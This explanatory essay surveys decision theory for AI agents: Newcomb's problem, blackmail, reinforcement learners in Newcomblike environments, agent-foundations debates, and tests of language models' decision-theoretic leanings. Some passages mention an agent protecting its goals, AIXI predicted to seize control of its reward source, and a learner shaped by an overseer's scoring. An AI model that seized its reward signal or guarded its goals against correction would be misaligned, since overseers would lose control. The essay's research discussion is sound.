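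Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defends this recommendation by evaluating policies from a point before the prediction is made. People who would take the right-hand box almost always lose $100, while those who would take the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it and so almost always lose nothing. By this calculation, taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, because that determines the probabilities to use in judging their policies.

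A causal decision theorist who could choose a disposition before the prediction would do the same calculation and might well agree. The example is therefore an objection only to the claim that you should still act on the disposition when you can see the bomb, and MacAskill seems right to reject that claim. The policy was a good gamble, but the person reading the note already knows they have lost it and can save their life by paying $100.

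Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin if you were sure that nothing similar would ever happen again. He grants that people known to refuse will seldom face blackmail, and that an engineer might build an agent with this in mind. But the engineer could do it by changing what the agent cares about instead of its decision theory. Suppose two prisoners who are clones of each other each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose also that each cares equally about both sentences. If the other stays silent, the total is two years for staying silent and ten for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse, so a causal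 decision theorist can choose it without any special theory.

An agent could use this method on itself. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had good reason to protect its goals, but in its chess example nobody was reading those goals to decide how to treat it. An agent that expects to meet blackmailers might serve its present goals better by acquiring some pride. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks such situations practically never arise.

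Part of this dispute is about the word "rational". Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests presenting the advice to one-box or refuse blackmail as a way of cooperating with your past self, so that someone could accept the advice without accepting a new theory of rational choice. A commenter objects that this gives up too easily on the question of what rationality is. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines several arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences, including some based on the benefits of deliberating in a certain way.

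An agent that redesigns itself before any prediction is made can leave much of this unresolved, because Parfit, Gauthier, MacAskill, and Yudkowsky and Soares would all have reason to tell it to become a one-boxer. Their disagreement matters for an agent that did not commit to one-boxing before the prediction, and for one that did commit but could still two-box.

### Is there a best theory to choose?

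The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there may be no fact about which decision theory is best. It says comparing them is like comparing programming languages, because the answer depends on what you want to do. The post lists eight possible meanings of "better", which favour different theories. In Newcomb's problem, if a miracle overrode your programming just as you reached for the boxes, two-boxing would be better, because the predictor would have based its prediction on your programming, not the miracle. But if we compare people who actually take one box with people who take two, the one-boxers are richer. We could also ask which rule a programmer should give an AI system, or which rule would make someone a successful programmer of AI systems.

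The post illustrates the danger of relying on intuition with "Floating Decision Theory", under which someone falling past the fifth floor of the Empire State Building should float to the ground. Floating would turn out better than falling, but the person can't choose it. If a predictor is certain to be right, two-boxing and finding the opaque box full isn't really an available option either, though it's easy to imagine.

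One commenter compares decision theory to chemistry before the discovery of elements and molecules. People then had several useful ways of thinking about materials and no obvious way to rank them, but they had not yet found a much better theory. The comparison is a reason to keep looking for a better decision theory, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

An agent choosing a successor can make the question more definite, because it wants the successor that would best achieve its goals. But the answer still depends on how it interprets "would". A causal decision theorist considers only what the modification will cause, so it ignores Monday's predictor. A functional decision theorist considers what would follow if its decision procedure chose that modification wherever anyone ran or modelled it, so it includes Monday's predictor. The two could choose different successors even if they shared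 all their goals and beliefs about the world. An agent may therefore clearly prefer one theory even if none is best in an absolute sense, but its preference depends partly on the theory it starts with.

### What learners do

An agent that learns from its rewards need not begin with a theory of what "if" means. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common kind of learning program, which estimates the reward for each act and takes the act with the highest estimate more and more often. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how likely the program is to take only the opaque box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion, and puts the 10 in that box with the same probability.

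| Chance that the program takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than one-boxing, so a program that keeps trying both acts learns to take both boxes more often. This moves it down the table, and its average reward falls from as much as 10 to 5.

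Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is best for an agent that has that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable here, because an agent known for it could earn 15 by taking both. A program that stopped experimenting early enough could still settle on one-boxing, because it would never find this out.

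The same thing could happen with self-driving cars. If a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, careful driving may prove better. But if the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers may learn to cut in front of them. The experiment missed this effect because it only measured driving carefully for a day, without being known as a careful driver.

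Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who knows your policy, goes to whichever city you are more likely to choose. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as you do, so the best policy is to toss a coin. A program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't settle on this policy. In a variant where Death's victims get 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and survivors get 10, the best policy is to flee two times out of three. Programs that reduced their experimentation slowly enough reliably found that policy.

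The result is different in the original version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor anticipates the act itself. A program that tried both acts many times would average about $990,000 with one box and $11,000 with both, and would soon settle on one box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows more generally that an agent that repeats whatever has led to high rewards in similar problems will choose as an evidential decision theorist would. The inductive agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer should also learn to take one box here, for the same reason that they learn to value lotteries correctly.

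A program that scores whole policies instead of acts can also learn to take one box when the predictor knows its policy. It could take one box for a thousand rounds, then both for a thousand, and compare its average payoffs, 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier studies of learning in such problems used this approach, and that learners then end up with the best policy they consider. So by choosing whether the program scores acts or policies, a designer may also be choosing which decision theory it will appear to follow.

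The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to earn a high score from an overseer, who scores the agent's actions by their expected utility. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. If the overseer is a causal decision theorist and gives more points for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent can learn to take both even though one-boxers end up with more money.

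*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) widens the range of environments to include those that keep a copy of the learner, train it on an invented history and use it to work out what the learner would have done. One such environment uses the copy to determine how the learner would behave if all its past rewards had been zero. When Newcomb's problem is set up this way, one-boxing is the best strategy, but not every learner will necessarily find it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) considers Newcomb's problem for learners that prepare for the worst case, as Kosoy and Pathak's do. It holds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the problem's causal structure.

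### Where learning and reasoning part ways

Learning can lead an agent to a policy that a causal decision theorist would never reason its way to. Suppose that predictors examined an agent's code on Monday, keep offering it boxes, and correctly predict its actual choices 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist that modified itself on Tuesday will take both boxes every time. Seeing one-boxers end up with more money won't change its choice, because it already believed that the predictors were accurate. A learner that scores each act by the payoffs that followed it will start taking one box after enough rounds, because its scores don't depend on when the predictions were made.

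Reasoning works better than learning when an agent gets only one chance. The causal decision theorist can work out on Tuesday that it should take one box when it faces the predictor on Wednesday, even if it has never met a predictor before. A learner would need to play many times and might lose a lot in the first few rounds.

Reasoning ahead can also lead to a policy that many learners would miss. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if they expect the agent to leave the $1,000 even when it can see the million. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would bind itself to leave the $1,000. But a learner that scores each act separately for when the second box is full and when it is empty will find that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more when the million is there. It learns to take both, and then rarely sees the million. It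 would learn to leave the $1,000 only if it compared the results of whole plans, including how often each plan leads to a full second box. Greene's prediction that experience will favour the norms that work best is therefore more plausible for agents that compare plans than for agents that compare acts.

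## What should designers build in, and what can the agent work out?

A designer's choice to have a learner score single acts or whole plans influences which decision theory the learner's behaviour will come to fit. The designer also influences anything else an agent works out for itself, because the agent has to start from what it was given. Wyeth would give an agent fairly little and let it discover the rest. Other researchers want a complete procedure that they can write down and prove things about before it is run.

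### Acts, policies and agents

Wyeth's three kinds of theory, which rank acts, policies and physical agents, differ in how much they simplify. Causal decision theory is an action theory and functional decision theory is a policy theory, but evidential decision theory can be either. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that evidential decision theory has two natural extensions to agents that make a series of choices, whereas causal decision theory has only one. Wyeth considers one evidential version closer to an action theory and the other closer to a policy theory. The debate over whether causal or evidential decision theory is better may therefore be partly about how much to simplify.

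An agent theory simplifies least, but designers who follow it may end up building something that has nothing to do with thinking. Wyeth points out that if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat.

Wyeth's main example of an action theory is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the act with the highest expected reward. Nobody could run it, so Wyeth proposes three tests of whether such a theory is useful in practice:

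- Robust definitions: arbitrary choices in the mathematics should make little difference. For example, a Turing machine (the standard model of a computer) can compute the same functions however many symbols it uses.
- Self-optimisation: experience should fill in whatever the theory leaves open.
- Continuous relaxation: the theory should have a version that a programmer can improve through many small adjustments, which is how engineers train neural networks.

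Bayesian probability does well on self-optimisation. Suppose two people are estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. One starts as if they had seen 1 head in 10 tosses, and the other as if they had seen 9. After 600 heads in 1,000 real tosses, their estimates are 601/1,010 = 59.5% and 609/1,010 = 60.3%, so their starting points hardly matter.

| Kind of theory | Robust definitions | Self-optimisation | Continuous relaxation |
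|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Strong for prediction, weaker for choosing acts | Proved for prediction, and for acts in restricted environments | Partial |
| Policy | Unclear, since updateless decision theory has several versions that are not equivalent | Doubtful for updateless decision theory, better for Kosoy's worst-case learners | None known for functional or updateless decision theory |
| Agent | Weak, since the best agent depends on the machine and the world | Not expected | No good one known |

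These are Wyeth's own judgements, and they explain why Wyeth would put action theory in the core. Wyeth admits to understanding policy theories less well than action theories, and wouldn't be surprised if an AGI later discovered and adopted a policy theory as its abilities passed those of people.

That might not happen if the core contained causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist that modifies itself on Tuesday will still ignore a prediction made on Monday, however clever it becomes. Wyeth could reply that little would be lost, because functional decision theory does better only in a narrow range of problems, mostly involving simple programs that someone can copy exactly. But that range may be widening, since companies already run many identical copies of an AI model.

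### Modelling an agent and building one

Wyeth's *Modeling versus Implementation* separates two reasons for wanting a theory of agents. Wyeth mostly wants a model that predicts what very intelligent agents would do. For instance, AIXI can be used to predict that an agent pursuing a reward signal would probably seize control of whatever produces the signal. This prediction could be useful even if no real agent ran AIXI. Wyeth believes Demski and Kosoy want to go further and build working agents from their theories, Demski from a version of updateless decision theory and Kosoy from a theory related to the worst-case learners.

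Kosoy describes a scale with four points:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact code that the AI system runs.
2. They prove theorems about an algorithm that is feasible in principle, and the code stays very close to it.
3. An idealised algorithm inspires the code, but rules of thumb do much of the work.
4. The ideal is something like AIXI, and there is only some reason to believe that real systems will share its properties.

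For safety, Kosoy wants to get as close to the first point as possible. Wyeth thinks doing better than the third or fourth is unrealistic, but grants that a model like AIXI is more useful for showing why a safety plan would fail than for showing that it would work. A very intelligent agent might exploit any small difference between the model and the real system.

Researchers can prove things about an agent without deciding every step of its thinking. Kosoy suggests that an unproven rule of thumb could propose answers with certificates that they are valid, much as the proposers in Amin's system must supply proofs. Another option is to guarantee that the whole system never does worse than some simple policy, such as doing nothing. The agent could then discover a great deal for itself within limits its designers had checked. This seems better than building everything in or leaving everything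 to the agent, provided someone can state the limits precisely, which is much easier for arithmetic than for human welfare.

Wyeth traces the wish to implement a theory to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that did much of the early work on agent foundations. According to Wyeth, MIRI intended to build transparent agents based on Bayesian decision theory. A commenter who had worked on the subject says this is wrong, and that building reliable agents was a distant goal while the immediate aim was to find out what researchers were confused about. The commenter had helped to write a paper on how this research could be useful, and only two of the uses it described involved building agents. The commenter says MIRI gave up the work largely because progress was slow and language models were arriving too fast.

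### Is there an ideal to write down?

A designer can specify ideal rationality only if it has a compact description. The AI researcher Richard Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the mindset of people who think it does, and explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one line. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness.

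Ngo also doubted that contradictory preferences are very bad when they lead to no bad results. A friend told him that if someone scaled up his brain enormously, a contradiction in his values would break his thinking, but Ngo thought that a much smarter agent could still be a patchwork, as people are.

Demski replied that his own view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that biologists still wanted a theory of evolution. Ngo then restated his objection, saying that "fitter" makes sense but "perfectly fit" may not, and that the same could be true of "perfectly rational". Demski partly agreed, but said the research started from idealised rationality and tried to make it more realistic. He described logical induction as a step towards reasoners with limited computing power. Ngo doubted that this approach would make much progress if the starting point was incoherent. Some years later,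 Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now close to the realism he had criticised.

Even if Ngo's earlier doubts were right, designers could specify parts of rationality, such as a rule against circular preferences. But without a complete ideal to copy, they would have more reason to let the agent learn.

### Which parts can experience change?

An agent built along these lines has a prior (its initial probabilities), goals, a learning rule, a way to work out what would happen if it took each option, and a rule for choosing among the options.

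The prior is the easiest to correct, as long as it gives the true hypothesis some probability. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches about even odds after 20 observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false, because 2^20 is about a million. No evidence can raise a probability of zero. Bad priors are also more dangerous for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. An agent that is almost sure a door leads to ruin will never open it, so it will never learn that it was wrong. Wyeth suspects that designers could avoid this problem by giving AIXI long records of past interactions to learn from before it explores.

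Goals are harder for an agent to work out. It can learn from experience that a goal takes a lot of resources to pursue or can't be reached, but it can't learn that the goal is mistaken unless it already counts something as evidence about what its goals should be. One commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation* proposes building an agent that knows its utility function is imperfect and works on improving it. If the function starts close enough to what people want, the agent might correct the remaining errors. The commenter doesn't know how close it has to start, or whether the agent would do serious harm before correcting them. Wyeth replies that this doesn't immediately solve the problem. The designer would still have to specify what counts as an improvement, and the agent would need that standard before it could revise anything else about its goals.

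Designers also have to build in some learning rule. The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues can come to rely on a simpler learner that they discover, but the original auction keeps running and determines how much they rely on that learner.

An agent learns little from experience about what would have happened if it had acted differently. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes both boxes sees what they contain, but never sees what would have happened if it had taken only one. Two theories can both fit everything that has happened and still imply different results for the option it didn't take. The agent can compare days when it took one box with days when it took both, but only by assuming that the days are comparable. That is already an assumption about counterfactuals, and a causal decision theorist would reject it when the predictor had made its predictions in advance.

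The rule of maximising expected utility, which is central to Wyeth's action theory, is perhaps the part that a designer can most safely leave out. An inductive agent starts by following whichever hypothesis bids highest, and still ends up valuing lotteries at their expected reward. Building the rule in is probably still worthwhile, because an agent that had to learn it could make terrible choices for a very long time.

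### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Developers build no explicit decision theory into large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They train the models to predict text and then reward them for good answers or completed tasks, so any decision procedure the models follow comes from this training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that a model may do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still look irrational, because researchers judge it by a different standard.

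In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have coherent preferences. They repeatedly made models choose between two of 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices. The utilities fitted larger models' choices better, and circular preferences fell to under 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

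Nobody had programmed these utilities. But a forced choice records a preference even where a model has none, so the method can't reveal the kind of gap that Thornley describes. The preferences may also depend on how the researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values models express in surveys varied a great deal with the format of the questions.

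Another team studied models' choices instead of their stated values. It asked models for their probabilities and decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis, then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be for those decisions to make sense. Many of the models were fairly coherent, but they had significant trouble reporting the objectives their choices implied. We would expect this of as-if rationality, since a model can behave as if it weighed a missed disease against a false alarm in a fixed ratio without being able to say what the ratio is.

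*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test, which covers beliefs as well as preferences. The test puts related questions to separate copies of a model. For example, one copy might estimate the probability of A and another the probability of both A and B, which should never be higher than the first. The researchers checked 567 such constraints by hand, on topics where argument matters more than data. As of August 2026, even the best models were well below perfect consistency. They were making the same kind of mistake as the manager with the February and March deadlines, although a copy that sees only one question cannot notice the conflict.

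### Which decision theory do they favour?

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI describes the current version as having 407 questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Another 130 ask what the model itself would do or endorse. Guessing would get 40% of the first group right. The original study found that models that scored higher on questions about the theories also gave answers more favorable to evidential decision theory.

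Cooper and colleagues reported that by August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly. Members of the team found that the link between understanding and attitude has also held up, with a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 overall. They also checked whether more capable models were just making fewer mistakes in applying a preference that all models share. This can't be the whole explanation, because general ability still predicted agreement with evidential decision theory among models that understood a particular scenario equally well.

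Other tests have had similar results. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models to 64 problems. On average, the models' answers agreed with evidential decision theory 84% of the time.

But a model can agree with a theory's answers without following the theory. Evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to nearly all the questions about attitudes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable 5 and its less restricted version Mythos 5, describes an attempt to distinguish them by reading what the model wrote before answering. In 102 cases, Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that evidential decision theory agreed, and it always gave the shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded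 that the theories disagreed, and it chose the functional answer 10 times. Twelve cases are few, and the model itself judged what each theory recommended, but the result suggests that what looked like a preference for evidential decision theory on the attitude questions was a preference for functional decision theory.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this explanation less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the dataset's team went through 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with evidential decision theory. On 13 of them, functional decision theory recommended the same answer as evidential decision theory, so the model departed from both. In one, it gave the equivalent of refusing to smoke in the lesion problem, which neither theory recommends on the team's reading.

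Changing the payoffs is another way to find out what a model is following. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation becomes

- one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = $990.99;
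- both boxes: (0.99 × 1,000) + (0.01 × 2,001) = $1,010.01.

DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, but Grok, given the same figures, still took one. With a 99% accurate predictor, causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both. Evidential decision theory favours taking one only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. The tester saw Grok's choice as a sign of principle, but Grok may have been repeating the answer it had learned to associate with the puzzle.

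### Training or reasoning?

A model would adopt a theory by reasoning only if it favoured the theory because it had considered the arguments and found them good. It could also favour the theory because its training data leaned towards it, or because its developers rewarded answers that sounded cooperative.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how easily training can change the answer. The experimenters gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If both players cooperate, each earns 1; if both defect, each earns 0; if only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. They sampled 16 answers to each version, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

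Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores (12 × 2)/15 = 1.6. Training therefore favours defection until everyone defects and scores 0, although a group that always cooperated would score 1. The programs that Bell and colleagues studied learned in the same way to take both boxes.

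The experimenters rewarded Kimi only for its moves in simple games, but its philosophical opinions changed too. After 70 rounds of training, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training, where the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker.

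Kimi's new opinion wasn't very coherent either. After training, it answered 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin is irrational, compared with none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, apparently after reasoning its way to the forum's view.

In this experiment the model wrote out arguments before each choice, and training reinforced both defection and the arguments that led to it. An argument in a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the argument persuaded the model. The model may have written it because similar arguments earned rewards in training.

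Better evidence for reasoning would come from changing how long a model thinks without changing its training. Anthropic did this and found that its models agreed more with evidential decision theory when they used more computation on each question. This looks like an effect of reasoning, since the same trained model reached different conclusions after more thought.

But more thinking also gives a model more time to recall what others have written. In one case, Mythos 5 worked through the theories correctly on the blackmail problem about a possible scandal and decided not to pay. It also recognised the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled the answer they defend, and noted that this was the expected one. Most of the dataset's questions are original, which makes it harder to recall an answer, though a model could still recognise the type of problem.

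Even if a model reasoned its way to a decision theory, it would usually lose that conclusion when the conversation ended and start the next one from the same training. To make the conclusion last, the model would have to save it somewhere it would look later, or its developers would have to train it on what it had written.
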